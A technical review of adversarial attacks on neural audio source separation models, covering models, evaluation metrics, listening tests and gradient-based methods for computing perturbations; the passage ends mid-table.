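# Robustness of audio source separation models to adversarial perturbations

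## What separation models do and how small perturbations can break them

Audio source separation is the task of estimating the individual sounds that add up to a recording. A separation model can split a finished song into separate recordings of the vocals, drums and bass, or split a recording of two people talking at once into one track per speaker. Speech enhancement, or denoising, is the special case of separating one voice from background noise. Karaoke and remixing tools use separation directly. Software that transcribes music, aligns lyrics with singing or recognises speech often uses it as a first step, so a bad separation can make their results worse.

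Neural networks, which took over audio source separation during the 2010s, have a known weakness. Noise computed from a network's internals can change its output drastically while being barely noticeable to people. *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Source Separation* (Takahashi, Inoue and Mitsufuji, 2020) examined whether separation models share this weakness, and it is still the main study of the question for music.

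### Mixtures, sources and masks

The usual account treats the mixture as a plain sum. If $s_1, \dots, s_J$ are the waveforms of the sources, the mixture is

$$x = s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_J .$$

A waveform is a list of numbers called samples, with 44,100 per second in each channel at CD quality. A separation model is a function $f$ that takes the mixture's waveform $x$ and returns a waveform of the same length for each source it was trained to separate. When only one source matters, such as the vocals, $f(x)$ stands for the estimate of that source alone.

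Developers train separation models on songs whose separate tracks are available. They add the tracks together, feed the sum to the model, and adjust the model's parameters to bring its estimates close to the true tracks. Most music research uses four tracks, or stems: vocals, drums, bass and "other". The standard benchmark, MUSDB18, has 100 songs for training and 50 for testing. Solovyev, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Music-Source-Separation-Training (MSST)* that commercial releases differ somewhat from the plain sum because mastering applies nonlinear processing to the finished mix.

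Many models work on a spectrogram instead of the samples themselves. They compute it with the short-time Fourier transform, which cuts the recording into short overlapping frames and gives a magnitude (how strong the wave is) and a phase (where the wave is in its cycle) for each frequency in each frame. Each pair of frame and frequency is one cell of the spectrogram. A voice and a bass guitar that overlap in the waveform often occupy different cells, so a model can separate them by multiplying every cell by a weight that is near 1 where the wanted source dominates and near 0 elsewhere. These weights form a separation mask.

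### The three models of the 2020 study

Open-Unmix has a separate network for each stem, and each network takes only the magnitudes of the mixture's spectrogram as input. Its core is three bidirectional LSTM layers, a recurrent design that passes information between frames both forwards and backwards in time, so the estimate for one moment can use the music around it. Each network outputs magnitudes for its stem. A Wiener filter can then reconcile the four estimates by dividing the mixture in each spectrogram cell among the sources, roughly in proportion to their estimated energy, so each separated stem is in effect a reweighted portion of the input.

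*Music Source Separation in the Waveform Domain* (Défossez, Usunier and colleagues, 2019) introduced Demucs, which doesn't use a spectrogram. Six convolutional blocks compress the stereo waveform into a much shorter sequence with 2,048 channels. A two-layer bidirectional LSTM processes that sequence, and six mirror-image blocks expand the result into four stereo waveforms. Skip connections link each compressing block to its mirror image, which gives the later layers direct access to the original signal, including its phase. Demucs has no explicit masking step; its last layer produces the samples of each stem. However, Défossez and colleagues remark that the skip connections and gated units would allow the network to represent masks internally, and this report returns to that possibility when it discusses how the model fails under attack.

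Conv-TasNet also takes in a waveform, but it uses a mask. A learned convolution turns the samples into something like a spectrogram, with learned patterns in place of fixed frequencies. A deep stack of convolutions, which covers about 1.5 seconds of sound, computes a mask over that representation, and a learned decoder turns the masked result back into a waveform. Solovyev and colleagues classify Conv-TasNet as direct regression of the waveform, which fits its input and output but leaves out the mask. Conv-TasNet was originally a model for mono speech at 8 kHz. Défossez and colleagues enlarged it for stereo music, and their version is the "TASNet" of the 2020 study. They heard more artefacts in its output than in Demucs's, including a constant broadband noise, but less leakage from other instruments.

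### Input gradients and adversarial examples

To train a neural network, a program computes a gradient, which gives how much the error would change if each parameter changed slightly. It then adjusts all the parameters in the direction that reduces the error. The program can also keep the parameters fixed and compute the gradient for the input, which gives how much the error would change if each sample of the recording changed slightly. For ten seconds of stereo music at 44.1 kHz, this gradient contains 882,000 numbers, which together give the direction in which a small change to the waveform increases the error most.

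A rough estimate shows why a tiny step in that direction can matter. If $g$ is the input gradient and $\eta$ is a small perturbation, the error changes by about $\sum_i g_i \eta_i$. When no sample may move by more than $\epsilon$, the worst case moves each sample by exactly $\epsilon$, with the sign of its gradient. All 882,000 contributions then add up, and the error changes by $\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. With random signs, most of them cancel. If every entry of the gradient had the same size, the worst case would exceed the typical effect of equally strong random noise by a factor of $\sqrt{882{,}000}$, or about 940. Real gradients are less even, and the approximation holds only close to the original recording, but the estimate shows how a model could tolerate audible hiss and fail on something far quieter. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014)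 gives an explanation of this kind for image classifiers. It traces the weakness to the largely linear behaviour of the networks and derives from this a fast way to compute adversarial perturbations.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) had made the discovery a year earlier, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, using image classifiers, which are networks that assign an image to one class from a fixed list. They took an image $x$, picked a wrong class, and searched for the smallest change $r$ that would make the network assign $x + r$ to that class. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they approximated it with a gradient-based optimiser. The optimiser found a suitable $r$ for every image they tried on every network they studied, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals by eye. They made AlexNet, a well-known classifier of the time, label a random selection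 of images as ostriches.

Random noise does far less damage than adversarial noise of the same size. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to images of handwritten digits, whose pixel values ranged from 0 to 1. People could hardly read the digits, but classification accuracy was still 51%. Adversarial noise with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced it to zero.

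They also found that the noise partly carries over from one network to another, a property known as transfer. Noise computed for a network with two hidden layers of 200 units caused a 20.3% error rate in a similar network with layers of 100 units. Noise computed for the smaller network caused only a 6.6% error rate in the larger one. Stronger random noise caused no errors in either network. Transfer varied widely even in this simple setting, with error rates from 2% to 87.1% across all the pairs of digit networks they tried.

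### Why classifiers do not settle the matter

Separators don't necessarily have the same weakness. Takahashi and colleagues point to several differences. A classifier reduces a large input to a few numbers, one per class, while a separator's output is typically as large as its input. The later layers of a separator may expand a compact representation back to full resolution, which a classifier typically doesn't do. A separator also has no classes and doesn't need softmax, the function that turns a classifier's final scores into probabilities, so its outputs can be any real numbers.

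I would expect some of this to make an attack harder, and some of it plainly makes one easier.

A small change to an input near a classifier's decision boundary can make the label wrong, which is a complete failure. A separator has no such boundary, so an attacker has to push many output samples away from their proper values before a listener or a downstream program is any worse off. But the attacker doesn't need the true sources or the training data, because the model's own output on the clean recording, $f(x)$, serves as the reference. The attacker looks for an $\eta$ that moves $f(x+\eta)$ as far from $f(x)$ as possible.

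The perturbation is itself a sound, so some of it may pass into the output even when the separation works correctly. This complication has no close counterpart in image classification. A fair test therefore has to distinguish a model that lets a little added noise through from one that fails to separate the sources.

Takahashi and colleagues believed they were the first to study adversarial examples for an audio regression problem, where a model outputs continuous values. They found that with full access to a separation model, they could lower its separation quality by several decibels by adding barely audible noise.

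### Access and motives

In the white-box case, the attacker has full access to the model's parameters and can compute its gradients. Anyone who downloads Demucs or Open-Unmix with the published weights has this access.

A gray-box attacker knows a model's architecture but not its parameters. Suppose a karaoke company trains the Demucs architecture on its own catalogue and keeps the model private. An attacker can compute noise using the public Demucs and hope that the company's version has similar gradients. Takahashi and colleagues simulated this situation with a second version of Demucs that had been trained with extra songs.

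In the black-box case the attacker has neither. Compiled commercial software of unknown design is a typical example. The attacker computes the noise on a substitute model and relies on it also working on the target.

Real systems can fall between these cases. *The SJTU X-LANCE Lab System for MSR Challenge 2025* (2026) describes a music-restoration system built around a frozen six-stem separator that anyone can download, whose output the team's own models split further. An attacker who knew this would have white-box access to the central component even if the rest stayed private.

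The 2020 study gives two motives for perturbing a recording. An attacker may want to make separation fail, along with downstream tasks such as lyric alignment, transcription or speech recognition. A creator may add the noise before release to stop others from extracting the vocals and reusing them. The noise is calculated the same way in both cases. Poor transfer between models helps protect a company that runs a transcription service, but it is a problem for a musician, who cannot know which separator people will use.

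*Amicable examples for informed source separation* (2021) proposes calculating an imperceptible perturbation of the mixture that improves the separation instead of degrading it.

### The separators of 2026

The models in the 2020 study are now old. The original Demucs repository has been read-only since January 2025, according to Solovyev and colleagues, and Open-Unmix receives only light maintenance. Most of their successors use Transformers, networks built on attention, a mechanism that lets each position in a sequence draw directly on all the others.

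*Hybrid Transformers for Music Source Separation* (Rouard, Massa and Défossez, 2022) introduced Hybrid Transformer Demucs (HT Demucs), which has one branch for the waveform, another for the spectrogram, and a Transformer in the middle that exchanges information between them. *Music Source Separation with Band-Split RoPE Transformer* (2023) presented BS-RoFormer, which works on the spectrogram alone. It cuts the frequency axis into uneven bands, turns each band into a feature vector, and applies attention alternately along time and across the bands before it computes a mask. *Mel-Band RoFormer for Music Source Separation* (Wang, Lu and Won, 2023) replaced those bands with overlapping ones on the mel scale, which approximates human pitch perception.

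The masks have changed too. As Wu, Ding and colleagues (2026) explain in *SubRoformer*, each weight in a complex mask rescales the magnitude of a cell and shifts its phase, and the weight can fall outside the range 0 to 1. Open-Unmix cannot adjust phase in this way.

BS-RoFormer has become a common starting point for new work. *Restore, Separate, Restore* (2026) and the SJTU system both build on a pretrained six-stem version. *Beyond SDR* (2026) compares BS-RoFormer with HT Demucs, the older Spleeter, and SCNet-XL, a recent convolutional model without attention.

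Prompt-driven separators drop the fixed list of stems. In *Music Source Separation via Stem Discovery*, Kallinen, Moliner and colleagues (2026) write such a model as a function of the mixture and a query that describes the wanted sound. In *SAM Audio* (2025), the query can be text, a visual cue or a marked span of time. SAM Audio is also generative, using a technique called flow matching to transform random noise step by step into the estimate.

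The table gives average scores for models trained only on the benchmark's songs. The signal-to-distortion ratio (SDR) is the ratio of the true source's energy to the error's energy, in decibels, so higher is better. The 2019 scores come from the original MUSDB18 and the later ones from its uncompressed edition, so comparisons between them are approximate.

| Model | Works on | How it forms the output | Mean SDR | Adversarial test on music |
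|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Unmix (2019) | Spectrogram | Magnitudes, then Wiener filter | – | Yes |
| Conv-TasNet (2019) | Waveform | Learned mask | 5.7 dB | Only with noise computed on Demucs |
| Demucs (2019) | Waveform | Direct estimate | 6.3 dB | Yes |
| HT Demucs (2022) | Both | Two branches combined | 7.5 dB | None found |
| BS-RoFormer (2023) | Spectrogram | Complex mask | 10.0 dB | None found |
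| SAM Audio (2025) | Mixture and query | Step-by-step generation | – | None found |

Searches of preprints and the web found no adversarial test of HT Demucs, any band-split RoFormer or any prompt-driven separator. Their better scores don't show that they are robust, because SDR on clean songs measures typical performance and an attacker looks for the worst case. BS-RoFormer has no obvious protection, since several versions of its weights are public and the white-box method of 2020 needs only gradients.

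Prompt-driven models might be harder to attack. The attacker doesn't know what query a user will type, so the noise added to the recording would have to work for many queries at once. Generating audio in steps adds to the difficulty. Kallinen and colleagues ran their adapted version of SAM Audio for 32 steps with fresh randomness along the way, and an attacker would have to backpropagate through all of them or find a shortcut.

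The closest evidence comes from speech. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) covers attacks on denoisers with noise kept below a strict estimate of what listeners can hear. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) includes a diffusion model, a generative design closely related to flow matching. The attack did less damage to this model than to models that predict the clean speech in one pass, even though the added noise was more audible. This is a reason to expect some resistance from SAM Audio, but the comparison is fairly loose because the speech enhancers take no query.

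## Measuring the damage and the level of the noise

A test of an attack has to report both how much worse the separation became and how much noise it took to cause that. Takahashi and colleagues compute both in decibels from the same ratio, SDR.

### SDR and SIR

Write $y$ for the true source, $\hat{y}$ for the model's estimate of it, and $\|y\|^2$ for the energy of $y$, which is the sum of its squared samples. Then

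$$\mathrm{SDR}(y,\hat{y}) = 10\log_{10}\frac{\|y\|^2}{\|y-\hat{y}\|^2}.$$

At 10 dB, the source has ten times the energy of the error. At 0 dB the two are equal, and below that the error has more energy than the source. Energy is proportional to the square of amplitude, so a factor of ten in amplitude is 20 dB and a factor of two is about 6 dB.

SDR lumps all errors together. Vincent, Gribonval and Févotte (2006), in *Performance Measurement in Blind Audio Source Separation*, proposed splitting them by projecting the estimate onto the true sources. One part of the estimate matches the wanted source. Another part matches the other sources, and they call it interference. What remains, apart from any microphone noise, is artefacts, such as the burbling sound that separation software often adds. The signal-to-interference ratio (SIR) compares the first two:

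$$\mathrm{SIR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{\|\text{wanted part}\|^2}{\|\text{interference}\|^2}.$$

Drums leaking into the vocal track lower the SIR. A hiss that resembles none of the instruments lowers the SDR but hardly affects the SIR. A large fall in SIR under attack therefore suggests that other instruments are leaking into the separated track.

Several formulas are called SDR. An older and widely used version first passes the true source through a 512-sample filter, chosen to match it as closely as possible to the estimate. Le Roux, Wisdom and colleagues (2018) showed in *SDR* that this version can miss severe damage. They removed all but a couple of narrow frequency bands from a clean speech recording, and it still scored 11.6 dB.

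Takahashi and colleagues used museval, the standard Python package for music separation. sigsep's *Source code for museval.metrics* computes SDR against the unfiltered true source, so SDR reduces to the plain energy ratio above, but it uses 512-sample filters to find the interference for SIR. Le Roux and colleagues doubt that separating out interference this way still gives much insight into neural separators, because it fits one projection to the whole signal while the networks' processing changes from moment to moment.

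### Three measures for one attack

With $x$ for the mixture, $f$ for the model and $\eta$ for the perturbation, Takahashi and colleagues define

$$\mathrm{DS} = \mathrm{SDR}(y, f(x)) - \mathrm{SDR}(y, f(x+\eta)),$$

$$\mathrm{DI} = \mathrm{SDR}(x, x+\eta),$$

$$\mathrm{DSA} = \mathrm{SDR}(y, f(x)) - \mathrm{SDR}(y, f(x)+\eta).$$

DS, the degradation of separation, is the number of decibels by which the attack lowers the SDR. Computing it requires the true source $y$, which a benchmark provides, so an attacker who has only the finished song can't compute it. DS is negative when the noise raises the SDR, as the helpful noise in *Amicable examples for informed source separation* does.

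DI stands for "degradation of input", a confusing name because a higher DI means quieter noise. Since $x-(x+\eta)=-\eta$, DI is the ratio of the mixture's energy to the noise's energy, in decibels. The noise has $10^{-\mathrm{DI}/20}$ times the amplitude of the mixture, which is about 3.2% at 30 dB and 1.4% at 37 dB.

DSA accounts for noise that passes unchanged into the output. It is the loss that would result if the model separated the song exactly as before and all of the noise were then added to the vocal track. If a model only passed the noise on, DS would equal DSA, so any excess of DS over DSA comes from the model's response to the noise.

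Suppose the vocals have energy 1, the mixture has energy 4, and the model separates the vocals at an SDR of 6 dB. The error then has energy $10^{-0.6}=0.251$. Noise at a DI of 37 dB has energy $4\times10^{-3.7}=0.0008$. If the noise is uncorrelated with the existing error, the energies add, and the SDR falls by about 0.014 dB. For an attack to achieve a DS of 5.83 dB, the figure Takahashi and colleagues report for Demucs at this noise level, the error energy must grow by a factor of $10^{0.583}$, or 3.8.

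| Vocal track | Error energy | SDR | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean separation, $f(x)$ | 0.251 | 6.00 dB | – |
| Clean separation plus noise, $f(x)+\eta$ | 0.252 | 5.99 dB | 0.014 dB (DSA) |
| Separation of the perturbed song, $f(x+\eta)$ | 0.962 | 0.17 dB | 5.83 dB (DS) |

The error is now nearly as strong as the singing. Its energy has risen by about 0.71, roughly 890 times the energy of the noise. Passing the noise through to the output would worsen the result by only about 0.5 dB, even if the noise lined up perfectly with the existing error so that their amplitudes added.

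DSA also depends on how loud the target is, which DI ignores. If the singer had a hundredth of the energy and the mixture, the noise and the 6 dB separation stayed the same, DI would still be 37 dB, but merely adding the noise to the vocal track would now cause a 1.2 dB loss. For a quiet stem, we could therefore infer little about the model from a DS of 1 or 2 dB.

### Medians, and what they leave out

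By default, museval splits a song into one-second windows without overlap and computes the ratios, including SDR, for each window (sigsep, *Source code for museval*). The song's score is usually the median over its windows, a convention that comes from *The 2018 Signal Separation Evaluation Campaign* (Stöter, Liutkus and Ito, 2018). Takahashi and colleagues follow it and report the median of these scores over the test songs. *Beyond SDR* still used one-second windows and the median over them in September 2026.

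The median keeps a few nearly silent seconds from dominating a song's score. Stöter and colleagues found that windows where the true source is weak tend to score lower, so they would strongly affect a plain average. But the median can also hide much of the damage from an attack. If noise ruins the vocals in 40% of a song's windows and does nothing in the rest, the median loss per window is zero, although no one could use the resulting vocal track. Noise that lowers the score by 3 dB in 60% of the windows has a median loss of 3 dB.

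Median DI has the same problem as a measure of how audible the noise is. The median can be 37 dB even if DI drops to 15 dB for several seconds, and a listener needs only one such moment to notice the noise.

The median excludes any window in which one of the evaluated sources, or one of their estimates, is completely silent, because museval returns no value for that window. If the true vocals are exactly zero during an instrumental break, an attack that makes a model put guitar into the vocal track there would not affect the vocal score. DI has a similar gap where the mixture itself is digitally silent, which is where added noise would be easiest to hear.

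The value of DS can also depend on whether a tester subtracts before taking the median or takes two medians and then subtracts them. The description in the 2020 study fits either order.

The main alternative is a single ratio over the whole song, which Mitsufuji, Fabbro and colleagues adopted for their competition (*Music Demixing Challenge 2021*, 2021). It discards nothing, but loud passages dominate it. For the best system of the 2018 campaign, they found that the median of museval's one-second values correlated with this ratio at 0.91 on average over the four stems, and the mean at only 0.71. The choice of score thus makes a modest difference for ordinary separations. An attack that concentrates its damage in a few seconds could make the median and the whole-song ratio differ much more.

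### Listening tests

None of these ratios measures whether people can hear the noise. The 2020 study tested this with a design modelled on ITU-R BS.1116, a standard for detecting small impairments in audio. The listener hears the original mixture, labelled as the reference, and two more clips, A and B, one of which is the original and the other the perturbed version. The listener has to pick the one that matches the reference. Someone who hears no difference is right half the time. Twelve people judged six-second clips, which gave 99 answers for each kind of noise. The amicable-noise study used the same design with 40 audio engineers, five ten-second songs and two noise levels.

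In an ABX test, A and B are the original and the perturbed clip, X is a copy of one of them, and the listener has to say which. Guessing gives the right answer 50% of the time on average. In *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, 15 audio and multimedia researchers compared 12 pairs of five-second clips. Two additional pairs contained obvious noise to check that the participants were paying attention.

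Accuracy in these tests overstates how often people hear the noise. If listeners detect it in a fraction $d$ of the trials and guess in the rest, they are right in $d + (1-d)/2$ of them, so an accuracy of 59% means they heard the noise in 18% of trials. Small tests can't reliably detect noise heard this rarely. With 99 answers, guessing produces 59 or more correct ones about 3% of the time, so a score needs to be about that high to count as evidence that the noise is audible. A test of this size would usually miss noise that people hear in one trial out of ten.

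An accuracy near 50% also has to be tested against chance. *Characterizing the adversarial vulnerability of speech self-supervised learning* (2021) had five listeners each compare 36 pairs and reports an accuracy of 58.89% as evidence that the clips are hard to tell apart. That is 106 correct answers out of 180. Independent guesses would do as well only about 1% of the time, so some of the noise was probably audible. However, the answers aren't fully independent, because one listener with sharp hearing or one clip with poorly hidden noise can account for many of the correct ones. The denoising study also collected 180 answers and averaged 59%, but it accounted for this dependence by resampling both listeners and clips. The lower bound of its interval was 47.8%, so its result is compatible with guessing.

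Both designs are stricter tests than ordinary listening because listeners can compare the perturbed version with the original, which someone streaming a protected song cannot do.

### How comparisons go wrong

A DS value is hard to interpret without the noise level that produced it. To compare two models, a tester should hold DI fixed, as Takahashi and colleagues did when they attacked Demucs and Open-Unmix with noise at about 37 dB. To compare two ways of hiding the noise, it makes more sense to hold the damage fixed and compare how audible the noise is to people. The denoising study did this by loosening simpler limits on the noise until they allowed as much damage as its own method. If two attacks differ in both damage and noise level, a tester needs a curve of DS against DI to tell which is better.

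Equal DI doesn't guarantee equal audibility either. In *Inaudible Adversarial Perturbations for Targeted Attack in Speaker Recognition* (2020), 30 people judged each of 20 pairs of attacked recordings. They found the noise less audible when the attack had shaped it so that the speech would mask it, even though the shaped noise had more energy.

A weak attack can make a model look robust. Computing the noise usually takes many small steps, and if the tester stops too early, the result reflects the optimiser's progress rather than the model's robustness. The 2020 study used 300 steps for its main attack, *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* used 150, and the denoising study used between 5,000 and 20,000. The denoising study attacked every model for about an hour on the same graphics card, so slower models got fewer steps. This is reasonable if the attacker's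 computing time matters, but it makes slow models look more robust. The study therefore repeated the comparison with equal numbers of steps and got the same ranking. A simple check for any such test is to double the steps and see whether DS still rises.

The hardest problem is that SDR can fall when listeners have lost very little. Take a perfect vocal track and halve its volume. The error is half the signal, so the SDR drops from infinity to 6 dB. Delay a steady 440 Hz tone by 1.1 milliseconds, which is half a cycle, and the SDR is about −6 dB, although the tone sounds the same. Le Roux and colleagues proposed a scale-invariant version, SI-SDR, which rescales the true source to fit the estimate before taking the ratio:

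$$\text{SI-SDR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{\|\alpha y\|^2}{\|\alpha y-\hat{y}\|^2},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\langle \hat{y},y\rangle}{\|y\|^2}.$$

This deals with the volume but not, in general, with delays.

*Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* found a related problem with squared error, the quantity in the denominator of SDR. Attacks that maximised it often just made the denoiser leave the background noise in, and the words remained intelligible. The study switched to short-time objective intelligibility (STOI), which *30+ Years of Source Separation Research* (2025) describes as a correlation between the short-time envelopes of the true and the separated speech. The objection to squared error is weaker for music, because leaving the other instruments in is itself a failure of separation.

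SDR tracks listeners' opinions better for some stems than for others. *Embedding-Based Intrusive Evaluation Metrics for Musical Source Separation Using MERT Representations* (Bereuter and Sontacchi, 2026) compared SDR with listeners' quality ratings of 50 songs, separated by three neural models and one ideal mask. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put everything in the same order, was 0.69 for vocals, 0.62 for "other", 0.43 for bass and 0.31 for drums. The 2020 study attacked vocals, so its main figures rest on the stem where SDR agrees best with listeners. In a second set of ratings, of vocals only, the correlation was 0.68 for conventional models but 0.18 for generative ones, so a DS for a generative separator such as SAM Audio would be hard to interpret. Both sets of ratings cover ordinary separation errors, and adversarial ones may sound different.

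Bereuter and Sontacchi got better agreement by measuring the squared distance between the two signals' internal representations in MERT, a neural network trained on music. This distance had a rank correlation with the ratings of 0.78 for vocals and 0.61 for drums. Such a measure is useful for scoring an attack afterwards but risky as the attack's objective. When the denoising study tried to maximise damage according to neural quality metrics, the attack made the denoiser output noise that produced misleading scores.

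If the separated track is going into another program, a tester can count that program's mistakes instead. For speech recognition, the measure is the word error rate. For rhythm analysis, *Beyond SDR* detects note onsets in the separated stem and the true stem, and counts a match when two onsets fall within 50 milliseconds of each other.

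## Computing the perturbation

Since an attacker usually can't compute DS, Takahashi and colleagues maximise a quantity that depends only on the recording and the model.

### The objective

For a mixture $x$ and a model $f$ that estimates the vocals, they look for

$$\max_{\eta}\ \|f(x+\eta)-f(x)\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad C(\eta)<\delta,$$

where $C$ measures the size of the noise and $\delta$ is the largest size the attacker will accept. The attacker runs the model once on the clean song and stores its output, $f(x)$, which stands in for the true vocals.

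A similar substitution exists for classifiers. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017) describes how to train them partly on unlabelled examples, using the classifier's current prediction in place of the missing label.

Moving the output away from $f(x)$ isn't quite the same as moving it away from the true vocals $y$. If $e=f(x)-y$ is the error the model already makes and $\Delta=f(x+\eta)-f(x)$ is the change caused by the noise, the energy of the new error is

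$$\|e+\Delta\|^2=\|e\|^2+2\langle e,\Delta\rangle+\|\Delta\|^2 .$$

The attack maximises only the last term. The middle term is negative if the change corrects some of the model's mistakes, so the error is certain to grow only when $\|\Delta\|$ is more than twice $\|e\|$. In the previous section's example, where the vocals had energy 1 and the model separated them at 6 dB, guaranteeing a larger error would take a change with about as much energy as the vocals themselves. In practice the middle term is probably close to zero or positive. For example, it is positive when some guitar already leaks into the vocal track and the attack lets in more of it.

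### Three ways to compute the noise

All three methods in the 2020 study use the input gradient, which takes one forward pass through the model and one backward pass.

Gradient descent replaces the limit on the noise with a penalty. It minimises

$$L(\eta)=-\|f(x+\eta)-f(x)\|^2+\lambda\, C(\eta)$$

by repeating the update $\eta\leftarrow\eta-\alpha\nabla L(\eta)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size. The minus sign in front of the first term means that a lower loss corresponds to a larger change in the output. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the attacker cares about keeping the noise quiet, so a higher $\lambda$ leads to a higher DI. The next section describes the penalty that Takahashi and colleagues designed for $C$.

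The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's work on image classifiers and takes a single step:

$$\eta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\|f(x)-\mathrm{sg}(f(x))\|^2\big).$$

The operator $\mathrm{sg}$, for "stop gradient", makes the program treat the stored output as a constant. The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, so every sample of the recording moves up or down by exactly $\epsilon$, unless its gradient is zero.

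Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_\epsilon\Big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\|f(x^t)-\mathrm{sg}(f(x))\|^2\big)\Big).$$

After each step, the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ moves any sample that is more than $\epsilon$ from its original value back to that limit. Takahashi and colleagues set $\alpha=\epsilon/\sqrt{k}$ for $k$ iterations. With 300 iterations, $\alpha$ is about $0.058\epsilon$, so a sample can go from its original value to the limit in 18 steps, which leaves enough steps for it to change direction if its gradient changes sign.

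PGD doesn't have to use signs or limit each sample separately. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* limits the total energy of the noise. It takes a step along the gradient itself and, if the noise $\delta$ is then too strong, shrinks all of it by the same factor:

$$\Pi(\delta)=\delta\cdot\min\{1,\ \epsilon/\|\delta\|_2\}.$$

The same study also computed gradients for a diffusion model, which runs its network 25 times to produce one output. Storing the intermediate results of every run would take a lot of memory, so the program discarded most of them and recomputed them during the backward pass. This made memory use almost independent of the number of runs but roughly doubled the computation. Attackers could use the same technique on generative music separators.

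### Why the search cannot start from silence

Takahashi and colleagues don't discuss the following property of the objective, which is derived here from their formulas.

For small noise, a smooth model behaves almost linearly:

$$f(x+\eta)\approx f(x)+J\eta .$$

Here $J$ is the model's Jacobian, a matrix whose entries give how much each output sample changes per unit of change in each input sample. The quantity to maximise and its gradient are then

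$$\|f(x+\eta)-f(x)\|^2\approx\|J\eta\|^2,\qquad \nabla_\eta\|J\eta\|^2=2J^{\mathsf T}J\eta .$$

Both are zero at $\eta=0$. The exact gradient is also zero there, because it contains the factor $f(x+\eta)-f(x)$. An attack that starts from the clean recording and follows the gradient therefore never changes the recording. The FGSM formula above evaluates the gradient at this point, so, applied as written, it produces no noise.

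The rough estimate in the first section, where the error grew by $\epsilon\sum_i|g_i|$, depends on a nonzero gradient. When the reference $y$ is the true source, the gradient at the clean recording is $2J^{\mathsf T}(f(x)-y)$, which is zero only in special cases, such as a perfect separation. When the reference is the model's own output, the gradient there is zero, so the attacker has to start by adding some noise.

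Researchers in other fields have met the same problem. Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms*, studied attacks on regression models such as image colourisers. They noted that using $f(x)$ in place of an unknown true output makes the gradient zero, and solved this by computing the gradient at a random point nearby. *Virtual Adversarial Training* also starts from a random direction, with a length of $10^{-6}$ for the first gradient. *Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization* (2019) reaches the same conclusion for distances between $f(x)$ and $f(x+r)$ more generally. For networks that reconstruct images from measurements, *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (2019) maximises a squared error minus a penalty, again from a random start.

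The energy-limited attack on speech enhancement could start from a perturbation of exactly zero, because it measures the distance to a different recording chosen by the attacker.

Takahashi and colleagues state neither the starting point nor the optimiser for their 2020 attacks. Takahashi and Mitsufuji give both in *Amicable examples for informed source separation*. They drew each sample of the initial noise uniformly from between −0.01 and 0.01, then ran 300 iterations of Adam, which adapts the step size for each sample, with a learning rate of 0.01. They measured the error against the true sources, so they didn't strictly need a random start. They may have carried the settings over from the earlier attack, which did need one.

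The starting noise has a root-mean-square (RMS) level of about 0.0058, so in a song with an RMS level of 0.2 its DI is 31 dB. That is not much quieter than the two levels of helpful noise in the study's listening test, which had DIs of 27.8 and 30.1 dB. For a song this loud, the optimiser would mostly have reshaped the noise and changed its overall level very little.

Gradient descent might have failed if the initial noise had been much quieter. Suppose $C$ is the norm $\|\eta\|_2$, one of the usual choices that Takahashi and colleagues mention, and the noise has norm $r$ in a direction that the model amplifies by a factor $\sigma$. The loss is then $-\sigma^2r^2+\lambda r$. For very small $r$ the second term dominates, and gradient descent shrinks the noise to zero. The noise grows only if $r$ starts above $\lambda/(2\sigma^2)$, which is 0.01 when $\sigma=3$ and $\lambda=0.18$. A penalty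 on the squared norm has no such threshold, because both terms are then proportional to $r^2$.

### The direction the model amplifies most

The same approximation shows what the later steps do. Leaving out the penalty, each step of gradient descent is

$$\eta\leftarrow\eta+2\alpha J^{\mathsf T}J\eta .$$

Any noise is a sum of components along the eigenvectors of $J^{\mathsf T}J$, which are perpendicular. The model amplifies the $i$-th component by a factor $\sigma_i$, and each step of the attack multiplies that component by $1+2\alpha\sigma_i^2$. After many steps, the component with the largest $\sigma_i$ dominates, as long as the initial noise contained some of it.

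This is close to power iteration, a standard method for finding the dominant eigenvector of a matrix by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix and rescaling it. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) shows that gradient ascent becomes power iteration as the step size goes to infinity, if the vector is projected back to a fixed size after each step. Balda and colleagues show that, for the linear approximation, the dominant eigenvector is also the best possible noise under an energy limit. Reversing its polarity makes no difference, because $J(-\eta)$ has the same energy as $J\eta$.

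Computing this eigenvector directly is infeasible for audio. For ten seconds of stereo music, the recording and the vocal track each have 882,000 samples, so $J$ has about $7.8\times10^{11}$ entries and takes up over three terabytes at four bytes per entry. Backpropagation gives the product $J^{\mathsf T}J\eta$ without building $J$.

An example with only two samples shows how fast the noise can improve. Let the model amplify the first sample by 3 and leave the second as it is:

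$$J=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \eta=\begin{pmatrix}0.01\\0.01\end{pmatrix}.$$

The output changes by $J\eta=(0.03,\,0.01)$, which has norm 0.0316. The gradient is $2J^{\mathsf T}J\eta=(0.18,\,0.02)$. If the attacker takes a single very large step in this direction and rescales the noise to its original energy, the noise becomes about $(0.0141,\,0.0016)$ and the norm of the output change rises to 0.0422. This is close to 0.0424, the maximum for noise of this energy, which is reached when all the noise is in the first sample.

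A sign step achieves none of this because both entries of the gradient are positive. Their signs are $(1,1)$, so rescaling gives the noise $(0.01,\,0.01)$ again.

The ranking changes if the limit applies to the largest sample instead of the energy. The table compares the same noises scaled first to equal energy and then so that the largest sample is 0.01.

| Noise | Output change at equal energy | Output change at equal peak |
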